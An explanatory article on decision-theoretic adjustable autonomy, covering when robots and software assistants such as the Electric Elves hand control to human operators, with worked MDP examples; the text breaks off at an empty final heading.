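# Decision-Theoretic Adjustable Autonomy: When a Robot Should Act Alone and When It Should Hand Over Control

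## The problem of when to hand over control, and early answers to it

Adjustable autonomy means that the share of decisions a machine makes by itself changes with the situation. A robot with fixed autonomy either drives itself everywhere or waits for a person's command before each move. A robot with adjustable autonomy does some of each, and its designers have to decide when it should act alone and when it should wait. The idea goes back to the 1990s and has since spread well beyond the laboratory. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) discusses it under a newer name, variable autonomy, for machines from self-driving cars to robots in social care.

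*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that has to take photographs at several places. It drives well by itself on open floor but has trouble in cluttered areas, where a human operator can steer it over a wireless link. The operator's time is valuable, and an operator busy with other work needs a while to turn to the robot, find out where it is and take over. The robot therefore has to call early enough that it doesn't sit in the clutter waiting for help, but not so often that it wastes the operator's time. The problem is when to transfer control, meaning to pass the right to decide or act from robot to human, or back.

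### Choosing step by step

Much of the work on this problem uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for the next choice, such as the robot's position and the photographs it still has to take. In each state the robot has a set of *actions* to choose from. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, a robot that drives forward into clutter may get through or get stuck. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The *reward* is a number for how good or bad a step is, with penalties counted as negative rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

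An invented example shows why this helps with handovers. Suppose the robot stands in front of a cluttered patch. Driving through carries a penalty of 1 point and a 30% chance of getting stuck, which adds another 20, so the average penalty is 7. A detour has a penalty of 5. Having the operator drive the robot through looks best, with a penalty of 3. But if the operator needs three steps to get ready, and the robot loses 1 point for each step it stands still, the total is 6 and the detour is better. Had the robot called three steps earlier, while still crossing open floor, the operator would have been ready on arrival and the penalty would have been only 3. A rule that compares the options only at the edge of the patch misses that plan, but an MDP can find it because the value of each state accounts for what is likely to follow.

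### Rules for a single moment

Several early answers were rules of exactly that short-sighted kind. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, review four of them. The machine hands over when the expected utility of doing so is higher than that of acting alone, or when its uncertainty is high, or when a mistake could do serious harm, or when it lacks the ability to make the decision at all. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes.)

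The expected-utility rule is the most general of the four. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), built it into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. LookOut scanned the email message on the screen and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user does want the service and another if not, so the expected utility of acting, for example, is

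$$p \times u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \times u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best choice changes where the lines cross. Suppose, again with invented figures, that acting is worth 1 when the user wants it and 0 when the user doesn't, that doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.9 in the same two cases, and that asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. LookOut should then do nothing below a probability of about 0.29, act above about 0.78, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. When a user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted action does more damage, so the probability needed for acting goes up.

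The other rules each seem to capture part of this one. A rule based on uncertainty uses the probabilities but ignores the stakes, so a robot following it would call its operator to choose between two equally good ways round a table. A rule based on harm uses the stakes but ignores the probabilities. Lack of ability is the extreme case in which the machine's own decision is worth almost nothing.

The arithmetic leaves out time. Scerri and colleagues object that Horvitz's method does not address a user who fails to answer. The objection is a little unfair, since LookOut withdrew its question after a while and waited longer when *p* was higher. But a missing answer did little harm in LookOut, because nobody else was waiting for it. It matters more when a robot has stopped halfway through a job.

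### How long a robot can be left alone

In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against how much its operator neglects it. A teleoperated robot, which a human steers directly from a distance, starts out highly effective but loses that effectiveness almost immediately once the human looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective at its best but stays at the same level when neglected. A robot that follows waypoints falls between the two, losing effectiveness gradually. They treat neglect as a kind of communication delay, because a robot whose operator has turned to another robot is in much the same position as a rover on Mars, which has to manage alone until the next signal arrives.

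In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) turned the curve into quantities a designer can measure. *Neglect time* is the expected time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is the expected time a person must spend to bring the robot back to peak performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one gives the *fan-out*, an upper limit on how many identical, independent robots one person can manage. If three interactions fit into one neglect period, the limit is four robots.

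They observed that clutter shortens neglect time, so the same robot needs closer watching in some places than in others. They also observed that performance may keep falling after the operator turns back, while he or she works out what the robot has been doing, so the operator has to turn back before performance reaches the threshold. Mouaddib and colleagues present their model as a formal version of what this line of work had described more intuitively, and they suggest maximum neglect time as one possible measure of how closely an operator is watching.

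### The Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned from using software assistants in their own office that waiting can cause problems. The Electric Elves project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each member of a research group an assistant called Friday. The Fridays rescheduled meetings, found presenters for research meetings, ordered lunch and tracked their users' whereabouts, partly with GPS devices. On good days this worked well. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* describes how Tambe's assistant detected from the GPS signal that he was stuck in traffic on an airport run and had a meeting postponed without any word from him.

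The Electric Elves project began as a study of coordination among software agents. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recall in *Electric Elves* (2008) that adjustable autonomy was one of several problems they did not anticipate. The most common and most difficult decision was whether a user would make it to a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge, but asking interrupted the user every time, and the other people at the meeting needed an answer.

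In the first version, each Friday learned its rules with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user which action to take and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It used the answers to learn two trees, one for choosing an action and one for choosing between acting and handing over control.

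Early tests looked promising. Then a flaw showed up: when the second tree said to hand over, Friday waited for its user indefinitely. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and waited for word from an assistant that was itself waiting for a reply. The team added a time limit, so that after five minutes without an answer Friday acted alone. Performance improved, and the team put the system into service around the clock, where, as Scerri and colleagues report, it produced some dramatic failures:

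- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, having over-generalised from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced a choice.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after over-generalising and running into the time limit.

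The time limit fixed one fault but introduced another. When it expired, the decision went back to the program, even though the second tree had just determined that the program should not make it. This happened regardless of how serious a mistake would be, so the same procedure governed cancelling a director's meeting and pushing back an informal chat. The 50 delays had a different cause. Each did little harm on its own, but the rule did not account for their combined effect.

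### Planning a sequence of transfers

The solution was to plan a sequence of handovers in advance, each with a limit on how long to wait. Scerri and colleagues call this a *transfer-of-control strategy*. They write H(5)A for "give the human control for up to five minutes; if no decision comes, the agent decides". A strategy may also include a step D that changes the arrangement with everyone else, for instance by delaying the meeting by 15 minutes, which has a downside but allows more time for an answer. The old time-out is therefore one of many possible strategies, and the problem becomes choosing the right one for each situation.

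To compare them, Scerri and colleagues compute an expected utility for each. Without any D steps it is

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[\,Q(t) - W(t)\,]\,dt$$

Here *P(t)* is the probability density of a decision arriving at time *t*, *Q(t)* is the expected quality of a decision by whoever holds control at that time, and *W(t)* is the team's loss from waiting until then. The formula averages the quality of a decision minus the loss from waiting over all the times a decision might arrive, weighted by their probability. For a strategy such as H(5)A, the integral splits in two. The first part covers the first five minutes and uses the human's response times and decision quality. The second part is the probability that the human doesn't answer within five minutes, multiplied by the quality of the agent's decision minus the loss from waiting five minutes.

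This explains the problem with one fixed limit. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. If answers arrive at a constant average rate, as Scerri and colleagues assume, a five-minute limit runs out on about 37% of questions to people at their desks and about 92% of those to people with a handheld. For users out of the office, H(5)A therefore usually left Friday to decide alone. That does little harm when Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, but a great deal when the user's is around ten times better, as the team estimated for important meetings.

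Scerri and colleagues' estimates for some typical cases, in arbitrary units of utility, show how much depends on taking control back:

| Meeting and user's location | Agent acts alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
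| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 |

The ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the negative numbers, which follows from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Asking first and then acting beats acting alone by a wide margin, except when the meeting is large and the user is absent, where asking gains nothing.

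Waiting indefinitely can be the right choice. Scerri and colleagues show that the agent should take control back only if, at some point, the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. If the harm from waiting builds up at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays constant, the prospects are the same after an hour as at the start, so an agent that was right to hand over control is right to keep waiting. A limit becomes necessary when the harm accelerates, as when a roomful of people grows increasingly annoyed.

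For daily use, the team modeled the choice of strategy as an MDP. Its state included who had control, whether an answer had come, the time relative to the meeting and the user's location, which made 2,800 states for each meeting. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. One resulting policy asked the user, waited, then delayed the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. Users could also forbid or require particular actions.

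### What happened in use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The Fridays usually made half or more of these delays on their own. Users and Fridays were therefore both making decisions, as adjustable autonomy intends.

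After the switch to MDPs, none of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as handing over control a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled comparison, because the users were the researchers' own group and no other group kept the old system. Some users also adapted to the software, turning up a minute or two early so that Friday would not conclude that they were late and delay the meeting. One of the fixes also owed little to planning. The reward function put an infinite penalty on rescheduling the same meeting a fourth time, which made fifty delays impossible. Scerri and colleagues reasonably explain the end of the repeated delays by the higher expected utility of one long delay, but the penalty alone would have prevented them.

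In an experiment on the policy itself, the team varied the penalty for rescheduling, recomputed the policy for each value, and counted the states in which it told Friday to ask the user, rather than questions that anyone received. As the penalty increased, the count rose and then fell. When the penalty is low, a wrong delay hardly matters and Friday can act alone. When it is very high, the right choice is nearly always to leave the schedule as it is, which Friday can also decide without help. The choice is close enough for the user's knowledge to justify an interruption only when the penalty is between these extremes. Varying the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar peak, but at the high end Friday acted alone because waiting for a slow reply was too risky, even though its own decision was poor. Raising the penalty for errors in such a system may therefore not lead to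 more requests for help.

Not every handover problem needs an MDP. The Fridays also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings, and the costs and pattern of bids in these auctions hardly changed from week to week. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP for that decision with three lines of code that gave the human a chance to decide and then closed the auction. The two versions closed the recorded auctions at roughly similar times. An MDP is worth using when response times and costs vary a good deal between decisions, as they did for the meetings themselves and as they do for a robot that crosses both open and cluttered ground.

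The meeting model also assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) dropped that assumption for emergencies, where the human sees the overall situation but may misjudge local details. Its method calculates whether enough time remains before a deadline to resolve a disagreement between the human and the agents. In a simulated fire response with a simulated human, it saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision.

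### The missing half of the plan

All of these methods mainly address who should decide, and when. Handing over the controls raises a further question, because the operator has to drive the robot, perhaps for many steps, rather than send back a single answer. The robot's condition when the operator returns it can also vary. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues (1999), in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, encountered this problem with a robot arm that serviced a mock space station experiment bay. A human had to remove a protective blanket before the arm could start, and an expert had to judge the crystals the arm held up to the camera. After any human intervention, the arm's record of where things were might be wrong. Ideally, they wrote, the robot would plan the human's activities along with its own and wait safely until the human was ready. Their planner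 did schedule steps for both, but by default the system still asked the user at each elementary action whether the human or the robot should carry it out, so the user, whose attention the system was meant to save, still had to decide when to hand over control.

Mouaddib and colleagues say their model fills this gap. They write that earlier approaches, such as those in two papers by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, concentrated on when to transfer control, whereas a robot and its operator need a policy for who should be in control and what that party should do. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Friday's policy did choose Friday's own actions, including the length of a delay, but it did not plan the human's actions. In the Electric Elves model, the user only gives one reply, of a given quality, after a random wait. An operator steering a robot out of a cluttered room needs a sequence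 of actions, with their own costs and chances of success, in the same plan as the robot's.

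## Building and solving the 2010 model

Mouaddib and colleagues extend an ordinary MDP to plan the operator's actions together with the robot's. They add how closely the operator is watching to the state, and the operator's actions to the set of actions. They call the result a mixed Markov decision process, or MI-MDP. Its policy determines who drives, how they drive, and how closely the operator should watch.

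### Two models of one task

The builder first writes two MDPs, one for the robot driving itself and one for the operator driving it by remote control. Both have the same states and rewards, because the robot and the operator act in the same place and want the same result. Mouaddib and colleagues give the example of a robot and a surgeon operating on one patient, who both aim for the patient's safety and low costs. The MDPs differ in their actions and transition probabilities. The operator may have manoeuvres that the robot lacks, and even when both can drive forward, they have different chances of getting through clutter.

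Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, generalise the 2010 model and give a small example of such a pair. Their robot crosses a 5×5 grid with four kinds of ground, and they assume these chances of reaching the intended cell:

| Ground | Robot in control | Operator in control |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 95% | 95% |
| Grass | 80% | 90% |
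| Gravel | 75% | 85% |
| Sand | 65% | 80% |

For a real robot, the 2010 paper suggests taking the probabilities from prior knowledge or from trying every action in every state often enough to estimate them.

Solving the robot's MDP gives a fully autonomous policy, which does badly wherever the task exceeds the robot's abilities. The operator's MDP produces a policy of pure remote control, which uses higher-cost actions even on pavement, where the operator does no better than the robot. The combined model lets the planner mix autonomy and remote control.

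### Attention and joint actions

The model also includes the operator's attention level *i*, a whole number from 0 to *n*. Mouaddib and colleagues suggest it could represent how often the operator checks on the robot, for instance once every five minutes. A state of the MI-MDP is a pair (*s*, *i*), where *s* is the state of the task. Attention can rise by only one level per step, and the operator can take control only at level *n*, so an operator who starts at level 0 needs at least *n* steps to get ready. The robot can take control back at any time.

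Every action is also a pair, (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a physical action by whoever is in control and *y* is a change in attention. A robot action comes with +, − or ∅, by which the robot asks the operator to raise attention by a level, lower it by a level or leave it unchanged. An operator action comes with ∅ or with a lower level, from 0 to *n* − 1, to which the operator's attention then drops. An operator who has steered the robot out of trouble can therefore go straight back to other work.

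The additions do not make the model much bigger. A 7×7 grid with three photographs to collect and three attention levels has 1,176 states, the product of 49 positions, 8 combinations of photographs already taken and 3 attention levels. If each party can move in four directions, there are 12 robot actions and 12 operator actions.

Mouaddib and colleagues explain in words that the operator can drive only at the highest level, but their formal action set is the same in every state. The programmer therefore has to remove the operator's actions at lower levels, which is easy to get wrong. Fu and Topcu include the restriction in their definition by listing the mental states in which the operator may take over.

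Every action in the model puts one party fully in control, so the robot cannot suggest a move and leave the operator to accept or reject it. For this reason, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, describe the 2010 model as one of direct execution. They add actions for giving advice and requesting authorisation, and make the chance that the operator accepts a suggestion depend on attention. Their model is still a standard MDP, as is the more general outline they had published in May, *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*. The solution method below therefore works for both later models.

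### Rewards and transitions

The reward for taking action (*x*, *y*) in state (*s*, *i*) is

$$R((s,i),(x,y)) = R(s) - \text{Cost}(x,y,i)$$

*R(s)* is the value of being in task state *s*, such as having reached a place to photograph. The cost covers the physical action and the operator's attention. Because it depends on both *y* and *i*, a designer can assign a cost to the interruption itself as well as to the time spent watching.

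Subtracting human effort from task success requires deciding in advance how much success a minute of the operator's time is worth. Fu and Topcu instead treat the two as separate objectives and compute policies for a range of weights. Under each policy, neither objective can improve without making the other worse. The drawback is that some of these policies choose some actions at random, including every policy on their grid that balances the two objectives. An MDP with a single reward always has an optimal policy without randomness, which makes a robot's requests easier for its operator to predict.

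The attention transition *T<sub>l</sub>*(*i′*, *i*, *y*) gives the probability that attention moves from level *i* to level *i′* after the request *y*. It allows for an operator who refuses a request, is too busy to respond or is away because of a staff shortage. For example, if a request succeeds with probability 0.8, *T<sub>l</sub>*(1, 0, +) is 0.8 and *T<sub>l</sub>*(0, 0, +) is 0.2.

Mouaddib and colleagues say that the full transition combines this with the two parties' own models, but they leave the formula implicit. It is a product:

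$$T((s',i'),(x,y),(s,i)) = T_x(s' \mid s,x) \times T_l(i',i,y)$$

Here *T<sub>x</sub>* is the robot's transition probability if *x* is a robot action and the operator's if *x* is an operator action. Fu and Topcu write out this product and apply it to a robot arm that puts objects in a box. The arm picks up a small object with probability 0.85, and a request for attention also succeeds with probability 0.85, so both happen in the same step with probability 0.7225. (They misprint one factor as 0.75, but the product is right.) Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the present state and action, what happens to the robot has no effect on the operator's attention. This assumption would fail if the robot made a loud noise when it got stuck and the operator looked up in response.

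### Solving the model

The value of a state is the expected total reward from there onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s,i) = \max_{(x,y)} \Big[ R((s,i),(x,y)) + \gamma \sum_{s',i'} T((s',i'),(x,y),(s,i))\, V(s',i') \Big]$$

*Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with a guess for the value of each state, often zero, and putting the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones. The program repeats this for every state until the values stop changing. The policy then assigns each state the action that gives the maximum.

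The equation Mouaddib and colleagues print omits the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This doesn't matter if the task ends, as it does when the robot has taken its last photograph, or if the plan covers a fixed number of steps. But if a robot patrols forever and earns a reward on every round, its total reward is infinite under any sensible policy, so the designer can't use the totals to find the best one. For an endless task, the designer therefore has to use a discount factor below 1 or add a terminal state.

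The choice of discount factor can determine the policy. Shekhar and colleagues give the example of a human driver choosing between two bridges. The first gives a reward of 15 immediately and then 10 with probability 0.8, while the second gives a penalty of 15 immediately and then a reward of 150 with probability 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.2, the bridges are worth 16.6 and 14.7, so the human takes the first, safe bridge. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth about 23 and 132, which favors the second. Asking for help resembles the second bridge because the robot incurs a penalty for waiting now and benefits later, so a low discount factor makes it ask less.

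### A rough patch, worked through

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a rough patch and nobody is watching. The figures in this example are invented. The reward is 100 for getting across and −100 for getting stuck. Either outcome ends the task, so the example needs no discount. The robot succeeds with probability 0.7 and the operator with probability 0.98. Each robot step subtracts 1 from the reward, even if the robot only waits, and each operator step subtracts 5. Attention subtracts a further 0, 2 or 4 per step at levels 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Each request raises attention by one level with probability *q* and otherwise changes nothing.

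If the robot crosses alone from level 0, the expected value is

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 100 - 1 = 39$$

If the operator is already at level 2 and drives, it is

$$0.98 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 100 - 5 - 4 = 87$$

To get from one to the other, the robot has to ask at least twice. At level 1, each step of waiting costs 3 (1 for the robot and 2 for attention). The request then succeeds or the robot is back where it was:

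$$V(1) = -3 + q \times 87 + (1-q)\,V(1)$$

which gives *V*(1) = 87 − 3/*q*. The same reasoning at level 0, where a step costs only 1, takes off another 1/*q*. Asking from level 0 is therefore worth 87 − 4/*q*, which is 82 when *q* is 0.8. The robot should ask.

Value iteration reaches the same answer without any algebra. This is what happens at *q* = 0.8 if all three levels start at zero and the two end states keep their values of 100 and −100:

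| Sweep | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 (cross alone) | 37 (cross alone) | 87 (operator drives) |
| 2 | 39 (cross alone) | 74 (ask) | 87 (operator drives) |
| 3 | 66 (ask) | 81.4 (ask) | 87 (operator drives) |
| 4 | 77.3 (ask) | 82.9 (ask) | 87 (operator drives) |
| 6 | 81.7 (ask) | 83.2 (ask) | 87 (operator drives) |
| Final | 82 (ask) | 83.25 (ask) | 87 (operator drives) |

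The value of the operator's help spreads down one level per sweep. After two sweeps, the best action at level 0 is still to cross alone, because no information about level 2 has reached it yet. Stopping the program at that point would produce a robot that never calls for help.

The answer depends heavily on how reliably the operator responds. Asking and crossing alone are equally good when 87 − 4/*q* = 39, which happens at a *q* of about 0.083, or one successful request in twelve. Below that, the robot crosses alone despite a 30% risk of failure. Raising the penalty for getting stuck lowers this threshold but never removes it. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, the robot still stops asking when *q* falls below about 0.013. A designer who wants the robot never to enter the patch alone has to delete that action from the model, but the robot may then wait there for a very long time.

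The robot's own skill also affects whether it asks for help. If it succeeds with probability *p*, crossing alone is worth 200*p* − 101. At *q* = 0.8, this exceeds 82 once *p* is above 0.915, so a robot with a success rate of 0.93 drives itself even though the operator would succeed more often. The operator's step lowers the reward by 8 points more than the robot's, including the penalty for using the operator's attention, and getting the operator ready lowers it by another 5. Each percentage point of success is worth 2 points of reward, so the operator's success rate must be at least 6.5 percentage points higher to justify the call. At *q* = 0.2, the penalty for getting the operator ready rises to 20, and the robot stops asking at a success rate of 0.84.

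The same formula can include a penalty for interrupting the operator. If each request also subtracted 3 points, whether or not the operator responded, asking would be worth 87 − 10/*q*, or 74.5 at *q* = 0.8. A discount factor of 0.9, with the final reward arriving one step after the crossing begins, would cut the advantage of asking from 43 points to about 20.

### Calling from easy ground

A joint action combines a movement with a request, so the robot can also ask while it drives. Suppose two easy cells lie before the patch, and the robot is certain to cross each at a cost of 1. If it sends a request on each cell and *q* is 0.8, the operator is ready on arrival with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With probability 0.32, the operator has reached level 1 and the robot has to wait for one more successful request. Both requests fail with probability 0.04.

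From two cells away, this plan is worth 82, while driving up to the patch before asking is worth 80. The difference arises because the robot waits for the answer during two steps of driving it would have done anyway.

Calling even earlier can lower the expected score. With three easy cells and *q* = 0.8, a robot that calls at once can expect 79.6 points, while one that crosses the first cell without calling can expect 81, because the early caller will probably get the operator's attention before it needs it. When *q* is only 0.2, the best policy starts calling five cells before the patch, though calling from that far away adds just 0.1 points. Calling can be worthwhile even when stopping to wait for the operator never is. At *q* = 0.07, the best policy is to send a request from the last easy cell and then drive into the patch alone if attention has not risen.

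Fu and Topcu's robot arm follows the same pattern. It has one small and one large object to put away. The arm succeeds with the large one 50% of the time, and the operator 75%. When speed is the only goal, the arm starts on the small object without help and asks for attention in the same step. The operator handles the large object once he or she is paying attention. When minimising human effort is the only goal, the arm never asks. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on effort, the operator still handles the large object, but the arm stops asking for attention once only the small one is left. If the operator is in control at that point, he or she tries the small object once while the arm asks for less attention, so that the arm can take over if the attempt fails.

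*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents that need clarification from a busy person. The agent can do other work while the person deals with its question. It can also keep looking for the answer itself, and may find that it no longer needs a reply. The robot has no such option with the rough patch, because nothing it does on easy ground makes the patch easier.

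### The demonstration

Mouaddib and colleagues had military uses in mind, such as personnel supervising several mobile robots, but they demonstrated the model with one robot and one operator. The photography task takes place on a 7×7 grid where grey cells mark cluttered areas. The robot starts near the middle with the operator's attention at 0, and two of the three places to photograph are in corners. When a request arrives over Wi-Fi, a graphical interface notifies the operator, who can either acknowledge it and pay more attention, or ignore it. At the highest attention level, the operator can take over.

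The operator is free to steer differently from what the policy recommends or to hand the robot back early. The policy contains an action for every combination of task state and attention level, so the robot can continue from whatever state results without planning again. However, the policy's values are calculated on the assumption that the operator acts as recommended, so they may be too optimistic for an operator who doesn't.

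The team also tried the model on a Koala, a small wheeled research robot. They describe the trial as successful, with the robot driving itself in free areas and asking for help in messy ones. They give no performance figures, such as the number of runs, the time taken or how often the operator had to step in, and no comparison with full autonomy or constant remote control. The trial shows that the model can run on a real robot with a real operator, but not how much time or effort it saves.

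The "I" in MI-MDP comes from an earlier version of the work, *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier, 2009), in which "MI" stood for "mixed-initiative" before the name became "mixed". Its abstract does report that experimental results "confirm the effectiveness of this approach" in common scenarios where full autonomy and continuous human control are both undesirable, but it gives no numbers either.

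*Heterogeneous Decision-Theoretic Autonomous Fleet of Operators and Robots*, a summary from the French research funding agency ANR, describes a later project on supervising several robots, the use that had motivated the model. The agency gave about €220,000 for three years of work from September 2014, with Mouaddib as coordinator and the manufacturer Nexter Robotics as a partner. The project aimed to extend the MI-MDP to teams of robots that patrol around a group of soldiers and take their advice. With several robots, one robot's call affects how soon the operator can answer another. The 2010 model can represent those other demands only as a lower chance that a request succeeds.

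## Checking what the model assumes about operator and robot

The 2010 model finds the best policy for the operator and robot its builder describes. But real operators answer late, get tired and make mistakes, and a real robot may be worse at its job than its builder believes. Later work accounts for these differences one at a time, though some of the tests use a computer program in place of a human operator.

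### An operator who doesn't answer

In the 2010 model, each request has a fixed chance of success and a failed request changes nothing. A robot that was right to ask once will therefore keep asking after a hundred ignored requests, even if the operator has left.

One remedy is to make the robot uncertain about the response rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator is equally likely to be at the desk, where 80% of requests succeed, or away, where none do. One ignored request lowers the probability that the operator is at the desk from 50% to 17%, a second lowers it to 4%, and a third to under 1%. With the rewards of the rough-patch example, the best plan is to ask three times and then cross alone. A robot whose model averages the two cases into a response rate of 40% keeps asking until the operator responds. The probability depends only on how many requests have gone unanswered,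 so the builder can add that count to the state and still solve an ordinary MDP. Fu and Topcu's model has room for such additions because it represents the operator's mental state as a separate MDP, in which the robot's requests, workload and outside events can all change attention.

People also differ in how willing they are to help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) used an online study to learn a model of how people respond to an office robot. The model outperformed the baselines by a factor of 1.5. With it, the robot asked for help 1.2 times less often and still received more help on average, so the gain came from better choices of when and whom to ask.

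Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2019), in *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, collect the operator's help in advance. Their method is meant for disaster recovery and security work, where operators can usually watch a robot for a few minutes after deployment but may then suddenly be overloaded. During those minutes, the operator marks a map on a wrist-worn tablet, using green for desirable ground, orange for inconvenient ground such as sand, and red for forbidden areas. The operator can also forbid certain actions in particular places, such as switching on a visible sensor. The robot then uses the same advice for every later plan.

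The planner keeps a separate score for each kind of area, based on the expected number of visits. A score of (2, 0, 5, −7) means two visits to goals, none to forbidden areas, five to desirable ones and seven to undesirable ones. The planner first removes the forbidden actions, then balances reaching goals against entering forbidden areas, and only then considers desirable and undesirable areas. If the scores were combined in a single weighted sum, enough visits to desirable areas could make up for crossing a forbidden one. The robot may still cross a forbidden area if there is no other way to the goal. An absolute ban requires forbidding the action of driving into the area, as at the rough patch.

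Vanhée and colleagues built this into a system for the NERVA, a small robot that their industrial partners already operated by remote control. A full cycle of sensing, planning and acting took less than two seconds. The planner is approximate, but in their experiments it always found an optimal policy when the robot could avoid the orange and red areas. These results cover the planner's speed and the quality of its routes, but not how much work the advice saves the operator.

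### An operator who performs badly

In the 2010 model, an operator at the highest attention level has fixed chances of success, regardless of how tired they are or how little time they had to look around. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites research showing that drivers fail to slow down enough for a curve if they do not scan across it some five to eight seconds before they reach it. That figure applies to curves, not to takeovers in general, but a car that hands over the wheel three seconds before a bend leaves the driver no time for the scan.

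de Souza, Chanel and Dehais (2015), in *MOMDP-based target search mission taking into account the human operator's cognitive state*, planned a search by a ground robot and an operator without assuming that the human could always rescue the mission. Their model, based on data from earlier experiments, includes random failures and an operator whose state the robot can only partly observe. The team was generally able to complete or terminate the mission, even when sensors, devices and operators failed at the same time. Ending a mission in an orderly way counts as a success here, so the result does not mean that the team usually found its target.

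In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues show how a machine can detect a tired operator without sensors monitoring the person. Their planner keeps a *belief*, a probability for each condition the operator might be in, and updates it from the results of the operator's work. In their main example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert operator succeeds 90% of the time, a tired one 30% and the autopilot 60%, so the human is the better choice for the next photograph as long as the probability that the operator is alert is above 50%. If that probability starts at 90%, one bad photograph lowers it to 56% and a second to about 16%, even without allowing for further fatigue, so the autopilot should take over after two bad photographs in a row.

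In 2,000 simulations, Costen and colleagues compared this planner with one that assumes the operator tires after a fixed number of tasks. The belief-based planner used less fuel, but only by a few percent when both planners had the right fatigue rate. The difference was much larger when the operator tired sooner than the planners' models predicted, because only the belief-based planner took the failures into account.

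They also tested the method on the computer game Angry Birds, where a strong and a weak program stood in for human players of unknown skill. A planner that treated the two programs as equally likely to be playing hit more targets than one that averaged them into a single player, regardless of how often each program actually played. Giving the first planner the actual proportions made no significant difference. The conditions of both tests favored the method. In the game, for example, the planner had learned each program's success rates from 150 recorded games and only had to identify which one was playing, whereas a real operator may match none of the learned profiles.

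### A robot that overrates itself

If the builder of the rough-patch robot entered a success rate of 95% instead of the true 70%, the robot would cross alone and score 39 on average, when it could score 82 by asking. No change to the part of the model that describes the operator would prevent this.

Competence-aware systems learn from human feedback how much autonomy they can handle. At a low level of autonomy, such a system has to present its plan and get approval for every action, while at a higher level it acts under supervision. Each form of human involvement produces its own feedback signals, and the system learns how likely each signal is. If people nearly always approve a manoeuvre, the system can start to carry it out with less human involvement. Learning from feedback in this way corrects an initial policy that relies on the human too much or too little.

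The method depends on the quality of the feedback. Costen and colleagues point out that one such system for a car assumes the human driver is always perfect. A supervisor who approves risky manoeuvres would lead the car to overestimate its competence. Feedback also can't help the robot distinguish situations that look the same to its sensors. Vanhée and colleagues give the example of a robot with only cameras that encounters a puddle in a chemical plant. It can't tell whether the puddle is deep or corrosive, so past approvals for driving through water could be dangerously misleading. An operator who knows the plant, however, can mark the puddle in red.

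### Several robots and one operator

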